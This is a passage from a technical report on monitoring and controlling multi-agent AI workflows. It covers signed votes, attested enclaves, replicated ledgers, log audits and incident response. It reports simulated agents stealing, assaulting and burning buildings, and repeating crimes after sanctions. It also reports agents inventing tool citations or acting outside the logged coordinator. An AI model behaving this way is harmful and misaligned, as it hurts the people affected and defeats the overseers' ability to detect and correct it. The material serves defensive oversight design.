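Detection can also prevent misconduct indirectly, if people behave well because they expect to be caught. It is doubtful that this works on AI agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested it in four studies, with 79 runs in total, of a simulated town where agents talk, vote and trade, and can also steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. All the agents ran on Grok models, because a Grok town had been the most violent in an earlier experiment.

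In 18 runs, a fixed rule refused harmful actions before they took effect. It blocked 341 attempts, and no crime succeeded. In other runs, crimes went ahead and agents could report them afterwards. When victims could report from anywhere in the town, a signed record of every action proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. The runs with the record also had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs.

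Punished offenders kept committing crimes. In the third study, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its prompt had pushed it towards crime, so the finding may not apply to agents with ordinary instructions. Signing every action without enforcing any rule left crime at the same level as in the unsigned runs.

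A good log may deter an employee who runs the coordinator, because that person can lose a job or go to prison for misconduct, but a company shouldn't count on a log to deter its agents.

### Letting the recipient check the grounds

A false payment is easiest to stop in the program that makes it. Checking two signed votes against a $100 limit is simple (see "Having participants sign their own messages"), but real permissions can depend on laws, contracts and individual consents that no single party knows in full. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) introduces a general method for such cases, with hospitals that share patient data as its main example.

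Under JustAct, whoever wants to act must put together a bundle of messages that justifies the action. Anyone who receives the bundle can then apply three tests, shown here for the refund:

1. The bundle rests on an agreement now in force, such as the finance department's rule that a credit above $100 needs two votes.
2. Each message in it is a statement that its named author really made. An invented vote from Carol fails this test.
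3. Taken together, the messages don't break the agreement. A bundle with only Bob's vote fails here.

Esterhuyse and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that new statements can't make a permitted action forbidden while its agreement remains in force. Any change to the agreement applies only to later actions. Dana therefore can't invalidate Monday's payment by objecting on Thursday. As with signed votes, though, the bundle could leave out an objection she made on Sunday, so her veto counts only if the agreement requires her explicit "yes".

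JustAct prevents a false payment only if the payment tool rejects every order that lacks a valid bundle. Otherwise, an agent can pay without justification, and an auditor can only prove the violation afterwards.

Esterhuyse and colleagues describe several drawbacks. Finding a set of messages that justifies an action can be a large search, and they didn't measure how long it takes. All parties must have the same view of the current agreements. If the finance department lowers the limit at noon and the paying agent receives the update at 12:05, the two will disagree about any payment in between. The agent also has to read every message used to justify the action. In the case study, a hospital had to reveal the names of three patients to the organisation processing their data so that it could confirm their consent.

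JustAct also has no general way to express a duty to act by a deadline. If the coordinator holds back Carol's vote, the paying agent correctly does nothing while the customer waits.

### Running the coordinator in attested hardware

A recipient's check also can't stop the coordinator from reading the customer's letter. An enclave can. This is a protected part of a machine whose contents even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Through remote attestation, the hardware issues a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. Carol's software could use it like this:

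1. Someone she trusts reads the coordinator's source code, builds the program and records its hash.
2. When her software connects, it sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the hash of the running program and a hash of the certificate for this connection.
3. Her software compares the program's hash with the recorded one, and sends her vote only if they match.

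*AEGIS*, the system described in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, does this for the routers that connect agents to AI models. Checking before sending matters because a client that checks afterwards has already handed over its data. Only the part that relays messages runs in the enclave, while accounts and billing stay outside. All four kinds of attack in the study worked on an ordinary router (see "What a faulty or compromised coordinator can do") and failed against AEGIS.

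The protection adds little delay. AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and the same relay without an enclave adds 3.7. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. The added delay grows with request size, reaching 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request, because the machine has to encrypt and move every byte.

The trusted relay has only 851 lines of code, which makes step 1 realistic. When the researchers planted ten faults in a copy and asked two coding agents to review it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a hostile programmer would hide faults better.

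A coordinator is harder to protect than a relay because it has to keep records between requests. AEGIS keeps nothing in the enclave between requests, but a coordinator's votes and log must survive a restart, so they are stored on a disk that the operator controls. The operator could restore yesterday's disk and restart the same audited program. The hash would still match, but Dana's veto from this morning would be missing. The paying agent can catch this by requiring a recent log head with enough witness signatures.

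Updates also add work, because any change to the program changes its hash, and all participants then need to approve the new version. Keeping the $100 limit in a signed policy file outside the program avoids a new audit each time the limit changes.

Even with AEGIS, the operator can switch the machine off, choose which account to use, and see the size and timing of messages. The operator of a coordinator built this way could still cut Carol's connection. The security claims also exclude side-channel attacks, which uncover secrets through physical or timing effects and have let researchers break other enclaves. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users rely on Amazon for the hardware and the signed statement. Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't establish that the program is correct. If someone typed a limit of $1,000 instead of $100, the enclave would apply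 the wrong limit.

### Splitting the coordinator among several operators

A company can also have several organisations run copies of the coordinator, called replicas, that must agree on every log entry. Byzantine agreement protocols keep the log consistent even if some replicas send false messages, as long as fewer than one third of them misbehave. Tolerating one bad replica therefore requires at least four replicas in total.

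Suppose the retailer, the logistics firm, an insurer and the audit firm each run a replica. Carol's software sends her vote to all four. Each replica applies the rules itself, and an entry counts once three have signed it. The retailer cannot approve a payment alone or suppress Carol's vote, and the service keeps running if one machine fails. No other measure described here handles both suppression and outages as well. The paying agent still has to check for the three signatures.

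The difficulties are mostly organisational. Four organisations have to run servers and install updates, and all of them can read the customer's complaint unless the log holds only hashes. The operators must also be independent. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) point out in *IA-CCF* that even the Diem Association, with 26 members, could provide at most 26 independent replicas. An attacker might also take over a third of the replicas one by one.

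IA-CCF is a shared ledger designed for that situation. It can prove which replicas took part in cheating, even when the group is too large for it to stop. The replicas sign a hash that covers the whole ledger, and a client's receipt contains signatures from enough of them to make an entry valid, which is three when there are four replicas. Suppose Carol's receipt shows her vote and the auditor's shows a conflicting entry in its place. The two receipts have six signatures in total, but there are only four replicas, so at least two replicas must have signed both.

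If a system of N replicas can tolerate f misbehaving ones, each receipt has N − f signatures, so any two receipts share at least 2(N − f) − N = N − 2f signers. Since N is at least 3f + 1, they share at least f + 1, which is over a third of the replicas when N is exactly 3f + 1. Even if all the replicas collude to rewrite the ledger, they can't take back the receipts that clients hold.

An auditor who finds a conflict replays the transactions between the two receipts and produces a proof that anyone can verify. Someone then has to act on the proof, and Shamis and colleagues assume an enforcer, such as a court, that can order the members to hand over the ledger and punish those who refuse. The system doesn't assign blame for silence, so if every replica ignores Carol, she gets no receipt and has no case. If a third or more of the replicas cheat, a false payment can go through, and the company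 can only detect it afterwards.

The prototype is fast enough for the support desk, which needs 3,000 entries a day. It processed over 47,000 transactions a second and returned receipts after two network round trips.

Blockchains are also jointly kept ledgers, and anyone can join some of the networks that keep them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) survey proposals to use blockchains for agents' identities, permissions, records and payments in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. They stress that a blockchain can't show whether an agent reasoned correctly, whether the information it found is true, or whether a tool call is safe.

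A smart contract, a program that the ledger's participants all run, could hold money and release it only after two valid votes. This would prevent unapproved payments of money on the ledger, but an ordinary bank refund would still depend on an agent outside the ledger.

Privacy is a further problem. Esterhuyse and colleagues reject a ledger that every agent copies because the rules themselves can be sensitive. For example, a rule requiring a hospital to show Pam's consent before using a cancer patient's file reveals that Pam has cancer.

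### Doing without a coordinator

CoordX goes further and removes the coordinator, so every party applies the rules for itself. In their white paper on its rule language, Hyland-Wood and colleagues explain that a rule may depend only on an entry's past, meaning the entries it builds on or cites. Entries that arrive later therefore can't change the verdict on an entry, and two parties with the same entries always reach the same verdict.

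For payments, a serious drawback of detection is that it can come after the money has gone out. Suppose the retailer has two paying agents, and both see the approved $120 credit and pay it at the same moment. Neither payment is in the other's history, so both entries are valid. The record will show that the approval was spent twice, but the customer will already have $240. The white paper acknowledges that its rules reveal conflicts but don't prevent them. The rules also have no access to a clock, so a vote with a deadline needs a named party to post an entry that closes it, which is part of a coordinator's job.

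Confidentiality requirements can restore the rest of the coordinator's role. Eberhardt and Habiba built their airline study around Talea, a design in which companies exchange signed records over the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. In the study, three competing hotels offer rooms to an airline. No hotel may see another's price or learn how many rooms the airline still needs, so the shared record becomes three private exchanges between the airline and each hotel, and only the airline sees all three.

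Eberhardt and Habiba limit this finding to parties that compete. A buyer, a supplier and a compliance service working on one deal might be willing to share a record. Only the messaging part of Talea exists so far, in a test environment. The gateways that would enforce budgets and permissions have been designed but not built, and each company would have to trust its own gateway. The study measured no advantage over signed messages sent directly between the parties.

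### One trusted service or none

The best argument for a central service is that someone has to do its job anyway. Someone must decide which of two simultaneous payments counts, track the remaining budget and, in the hotel case, compare the offers. A program built for these tasks is easier to audit than a hub that nobody planned. With one service, there is also only one program to patch and one log to check.

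Evidence for this side comes from the fourth study in the simulated town, where the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the central host. No crime succeeded while the host was honest, and none succeeded with a shared record that every organisation checked for itself. All three researchers helped design the shared record, so they had no reason to favour the central host.

Outsiders cannot see when an honest operator stops being honest, which is the case against relying on one. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let 71 crimes by its own agents succeed. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against those agents and all 55 of their false accusations against innocent agents. With the shared record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs.

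The victims did little to protect themselves beyond repeatedly filing reports that had no effect. None proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a single model and gave the agents no way to attack the protocol, so the study shows what independent checking achieves when the cryptography and software work as intended.

How much protection a coordinator needs therefore depends on whether its operator gains by cheating the others. If one company owns the agents, the coordinator and the bank account, its main worries are intruders and dishonest employees. It can keep a central coordinator to order events and maintain the record, and put the payment tool under different administrators, with its own caps and its own check of the votes. Separating the payment tool in this way is probably the best value of all the measures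 here, because it needs no new hardware or partners.

If two companies have opposing interests, whichever one pays or releases data should check for itself that the payment or release is justified. Replicas at several organisations make sense when those organisations share control of something valuable and none of them should be able to decide alone.

### Matching the measures to the stakes

Shahid and colleagues recommend adopting CHAP in six stages:

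1. The core, with a simple coordinator and log
2. Human review
3. Shadow, trial and production modes
4. Routing of work by cost, risk or urgency
5. Verified identities and signatures, when accountability crosses teams, vendors or regulatory boundaries
6. Outside receipts, when third parties must be able to verify the evidence offline

This order suits a team mainly worried about agents writing bad drafts. It works less well when agents can spend money, because it bases the need for signatures on organisational boundaries rather than the possible loss. A small shop whose bot pays refunds crosses no such boundary, so it could stay at stage 4 indefinitely without signing anything. A company could also complete all six stages and still pay a forged order, since no stage requires a spending cap or a check by the paying agent.

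The table below starts from the possible harm instead. Each of the first three rows adds to the row above it.

| What could go wrong | Can the company undo it? | Sensible measures | Nearest CHAP stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent writes a bad draft, which a person reads before it goes out | Yes | One coordinator, a log, and backups under a different password | 1 to 3 |
| False refunds of up to $100 each | Sometimes | Caps in the payment tool, signed votes that the paying agent checks, and a log head registered every minute | 5 and 6, plus the caps and the agent's check |
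| A single false payment of $50,000 | Rarely | A receipt before payment, and a delay long enough for a person to cancel | 5 and 6, plus the delay |
| Release of medical records to the wrong party | No | A check of the grounds before every release, encrypted files outside the log, and attested hardware if the coordinator must read them | 5 for the signatures; the rest is outside the stages |
| Misuse of a fund that several companies control jointly | Rarely | Replicas at four or more independent organisations, with receipts that identify cheats | None, since CHAP has no Byzantine agreement |

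## Checking the record and acting on a discrepancy

Signed votes, linked entries and receipts deter a dishonest administrator only if that person expects somebody to check them. A company therefore has to decide who runs each check, how often, and who hears about a failure. For the refund workflow, the schedule could look like this:

| Who | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|
| The paying agent | The signed votes and the amount behind the order | Before every payment |
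| Each participant's software | That the new log head extends the last one | Every minute |
| Each participant's software | That the log holds every message the participant sent, and none that they didn't | Every hour |
| The auditor's program | All links, signatures, receipts and rules, over the whole log | Every night |
| A finance employee | That every refund on the bank statement matches one payment order | Every day |
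| The auditor in person | Whether a selection of decisions made sense | Every month |

Alarms should go to someone who doesn't report to the coordinator's administrators. The nightly program should also report success, for example "3,000 entries checked, no errors", because silence could also mean that it has crashed.

Shahid and colleagues describe a drug manufacturer that prepares for an inspection with a single query for the entries about one batch. A dishonest coordinator could leave an awkward entry out of the answer, so the auditor should download the full log, check it against a registered head, and then search her own copy.

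### Why checking a sample is weak

Suppose someone has altered 10 of 10,000 entries, and the auditor checks the signatures on 300 entries chosen at random. She misses the fraud if all 10 altered entries are among the 9,700 she didn't check. The chance of that is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so she finds an altered entry only about 26% of the time.

| Entries checked | Chance of finding at least one of 10 altered entries | Chance of finding a single altered entry |
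|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 10% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for payments, because a thief may need to alter only one entry.

Checking every signature takes very little time. Figuera measured 0.28 milliseconds per record on a laptop. At that rate, 10,000 entries take 2.8 seconds, and a year of the support desk's log (3,000 entries on each of 250 working days) takes three and a half minutes. CHAP envelopes may take longer, but even if each took ten times as long, the year's log would take 35 minutes.

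Sampling still makes sense for work that needs human judgement. If the auditor spends five minutes on each refund, 300 refunds take 25 hours. She could read every case above $100 and a random selection of the rest. The operator mustn't learn in advance which cases she will pick, because a dishonest operator could handle those honestly and cheat in the others.

### Testing the checks on a damaged log

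Before relying on these checks, a team should damage a copy of the log and see whether its software detects the damage. The table assumes that participants sign their messages, that the coordinator adds the links, and that an outside service holds the head after entry 2026. The tester makes each change twice and recomputes all later links the second time, as a dishonest operator would.

| Change | What should fail at first | What should fail after recomputing |
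|---|---|---|
| Alter: turn Alice's $120 into $1,200 in entry 2019 | Her signature and the next link | Her signature and the comparison with the registered head |
| Delete: remove Carol's vote, entry 2022 | The next link | The registered head, and the rule that requires two votes |
| Reorder: move the payment order ahead of the votes | The links | The registered head, and the rule that the vote must close first |
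| Replay: add a second copy of Bob's vote | The links and the search for repeated identifiers | The registered head and the search for repeated identifiers |
| Cut off the end: drop entries 2024 to 2026 | The registered head only | The same, since there are no later links |
| Two heads: sign different heads for entry 2026 and give one to the auditor and one to the paying agent | The comparison between the two recipients | The same |

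The tester should also send Bob's vote twice to a running test coordinator, which should reject the second copy. The tester should also offer both heads to a witness, which should refuse to sign the second head.

Writing down the expected failure before each test helps because a damaged file can fail for the wrong reason. If a typing error makes the altered entry unreadable, the software will reject it before checking the signature, so the signature check will remain untested.

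Some tests should pass, including those on an untouched log and on a log that has grown since its last registered head. Toraman reports that the reference software for his record format wrongly treats such growth as a conflict. If the tester supplies no outside head, the software should report that it couldn't check whether the end of the log is missing, because a plain "valid" would be misleading.

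Toraman's project publishes 25 deliberately bad test files, which a CHAP team could use as a model. An independent program flagged all 23 that existed in July. The clearest case joined records from two genuine logs, each valid on its own. The equivalent test in CHAP would insert an entry from a training workspace.

Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems. Toraman gave five properly signed but contradictory or malformed records to verifiers in five programming languages, and every verifier accepted every record. One record named a simulation as the actor behind a bank transfer but marked the transfer as real and executed. Another had a date in month 13. Three of the verifiers were ports of the Python one, which was itself written against the original TypeScript version. Someone who has read the specification but not the code should therefore write some of the tests.

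### From a symptom to its cause

A failed check shows an inconsistency but seldom explains it. Most symptoms have both an innocent and a dishonest explanation:

| Symptom | Possible software fault | Possible misconduct | What to compare first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken link | A crash during a write, or a new hashing rule without a version number | Someone edited or deleted an entry | The entry with the sender's copy and last night's backup |
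| A bad signature | Two programs write the same number differently, or the verifier has an old list of keys | Someone altered the message or signed with another key | The stored bytes with the sender's bytes |
| A missing receipt | An outage at the transparency service, or a scheduled job that stopped | The operator held back a head | The service's log with the coordinator's record of what it sent |
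| Conflicting heads | Two copies of the coordinator lost contact | The operator showed people different logs | The two full logs, from the point where they split |
| A log that ends before a registered head | Someone restored an old backup | Someone deleted the latest entries | The participants' copies with the missing entries |
| Two entries with the same number | A repeated delivery, if they are identical | Two versions of history, if they differ | The two entries, byte by byte |

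Toraman's draft requires verification software to report which check failed and forbids it to name a cause it hasn't observed. For instance, if the log conflicts with a properly signed head, somebody may have deleted entries, the issuer may have signed two histories, or the signer may have made a mistake, and the comparison alone can't show which of these happened.

The draft also forbids the software from attributing a fault in one object to another. Suppose a customer who wants a larger refund gives the auditor an invented log head without a valid signature. The software should report that the head is unusable. If it reported a damaged log instead, anyone could use an invented head to accuse the retailer of fraud. According to Toraman, all the project's verifiers currently make a version of this mistake.

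The Ed25519 specification permits two slightly different ways to check a signature, and a dishonest signer can construct a signature that passes only the looser check. Bob could then cast a vote that the coordinator's software accepts and the auditor's rejects, and later deny having voted. Toraman's draft prescribes the stricter check for everyone, and a CHAP workspace should likewise choose a single check for everyone to use.

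The pattern of failures can suggest the cause. A bug in a new software version tends to break many unrelated entries as soon as the version is installed. Theft is more likely if the only bad entry is one that moved money. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an intruder can crash a machine to make tampering look like an accident. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the company should assume tampering when deciding whether to take any action it can't undo.

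### The first hours after an alarm

The company should act in this order:

1. **Stop payments in the payment tool or at the bank.** CHAP has a command for pausing work, but it goes through the coordinator, and a compromised coordinator could confirm the pause and carry on. The workflow can continue to accept complaints and prepare drafts.
2. **Preserve copies.** Someone outside the coordinator's team should copy the log, the database, the signed heads and the receipts, and collect the participants' own copies before their software deletes old messages. Disconnecting the machine from the network is better than switching it off, which erases its memory. The team should register a hash of each copy with an outside service, so that nobody can later accuse the investigators of changing the evidence.
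3. **Replace keys and passwords.** This includes everything the coordinator's machine could read, such as the database password and the credentials for AI models. The security team should create the replacements on a different machine and record when the theft may have begun.
4. **Rebuild the state from signed entries.** The team starts at the last head that outside parties hold and agree on. After that point, it accepts only entries with a valid participant signature and works out the coordinator's own decisions again from the rules.

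If a known thief is actively using a password, the team should disable it at once and not wait for step 3.

Suppose the last agreed head covers entries up to 2018, and the log now contains a payment order for $1,200. Alice's software has her signed edit for $120, and Bob's and Carol's each have a signed vote for that edit. The team applies the $100 limit, finds two valid votes, and concludes that the correct credit was $120. The bank's records show that $1,200 went out, so the company is missing $1,080.

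The team then records the correction in new entries, as in a CHAP rollback, and leaves the false order in place as evidence. Restoring last night's backup would be quicker but would also lose every legitimate message sent since. If the coordinator dropped a message, its sender can resubmit it with the original identifier, but the message can't be recovered if nobody kept a copy.

Stopping every payment is disruptive, and a missing receipt usually means an outage, so the company could hold only credits above $100 for the first hour and stop everything if the receipt still hasn't arrived. Conflicting heads justify an immediate stop, because a second payment may already be on its way even if the cause is innocent.

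### What a perfect record leaves out

A log can pass every check and still describe a bad decision, for example because Carol approved the $120 credit without reading the draft. Nguyen and colleagues list several ways this can happen. A request labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" might hide five tool calls, including a search through 50,000 customer records. Reviewers who face too many requests may start to click "Approve All". If the system automatically approves requests that go unanswered for two hours, an attacker might submit one on a Friday evening. The list doesn't show how often any of this happens.

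The times in the log are weak evidence of whether a reviewer read a draft. If Carol approves a ten-page draft four seconds after it reaches her, she probably hasn't read it, though a ten-minute gap doesn't prove that she has. A more direct test is to slip in an occasional draft with an obvious error, such as a $1,200 credit for a $40 order, and count how many reviewers catch it. The payment tool must refuse these test cases in case a reviewer approves one.

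An invented citation is easier to check. CHAP lets an agent cite a tool call with hashes of its input and output, so the auditor can get the original record from the order system and check it against the hashes. If the system has no such record, the agent may have made it up. Even a genuine record may not support what the agent wrote, and someone has to read both to find out.

Actions taken outside the coordinator leave no entry in the record. The daily comparison with the bank statement finds refunds without a payment order, but the auditor needs the customer database's logs to see that an agent copied the customer list. An entry can also overstate what happened. In Toraman's format, "executed" means only that the agent's software sent or attempted the action, and the bank may have refused it.

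If the policy itself is wrong, the log will still pass every check against it, so somebody who knows what the finance department intended has to read the policy, preferably before it takes effect.

### CHAP's eight evaluation questions

Shahid and colleagues list eight questions that a CHAP deployment should be able to answer. Here they are in shortened form, applied to the refund case:

| Question | Answer from the log | Remaining doubt |
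|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the task, to whom, under which policy? | Alice, to the triage bot, under a named policy version | The company must have kept the policy's text |
| Which agent version did the work, and what did it cite? | The version in the bot's name, and the records it listed | The bot may have run other software or left sources out |
| Did anyone review, approve, reject, change, decline or escalate it? | Alice changed it, and Bob and Carol approved the credit | Whether they read it |
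| What changed, who changed it, and why? | The exact edits, with Alice's reason | Whether her reason is the real one |
| Was the work in shadow, trial or production mode? | The mode that the coordinator recorded | Whether the coordinator enforced it |
| Did anyone abstain, and on what grounds? | Any declared abstention, with its category | Whether a silent participant abstained or the coordinator dropped the message |
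| Was there a handoff, vote, pause, rollback or similar event? | The vote in entries 2020 to 2023 | Events that the coordinator didn't record |
| Can an authorised outsider verify that nobody silently altered the log? | Not with the default profiles | Needs a head outside the operator's control, and witnesses against split logs |

The log is most useful for answering the fourth question. CHAP has an optional flag that records whether a reviewer kept the agent's decision and improved its wording, or replaced the decision. A company can use this flag to tell whether an agent's problem is poor writing or poor judgment.

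The first seven questions concern what the log contains, and their answers are only as reliable as the answer to the eighth. None of them covers payments that the bank made but the log lacks. A company should add a question about such payments, and another about who last ran the checks and when.

### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These would usually include a workflow that screens job applicants, but probably not a refund desk.

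Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Under Article 19, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems (BAUER GROUP, *Record-Keeping*).

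As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex gives two new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
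| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A company that buys a screening agent in 2028 therefore can't assume that the agent meets Article 12.

None of the three articles requires tamper evidence. They don't mention signatures, hash chains or outside receipts, and a database that an administrator can edit could satisfy their wording. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems also cover attacks by third parties, so a regulator might expect some protection against intruders, but that protection need not stop the operator from altering the record.

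Technical standards may eventually require more. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and that the others are still in development. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, so a future logging standard could matter a good deal in practice.

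The six-month minimum is also short for settling disputes. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a regulator who asks about financial advice five years later. A company that expects such questions should keep its logs, keys and policy versions for as long as a claim can arise, within the limits of data protection law.
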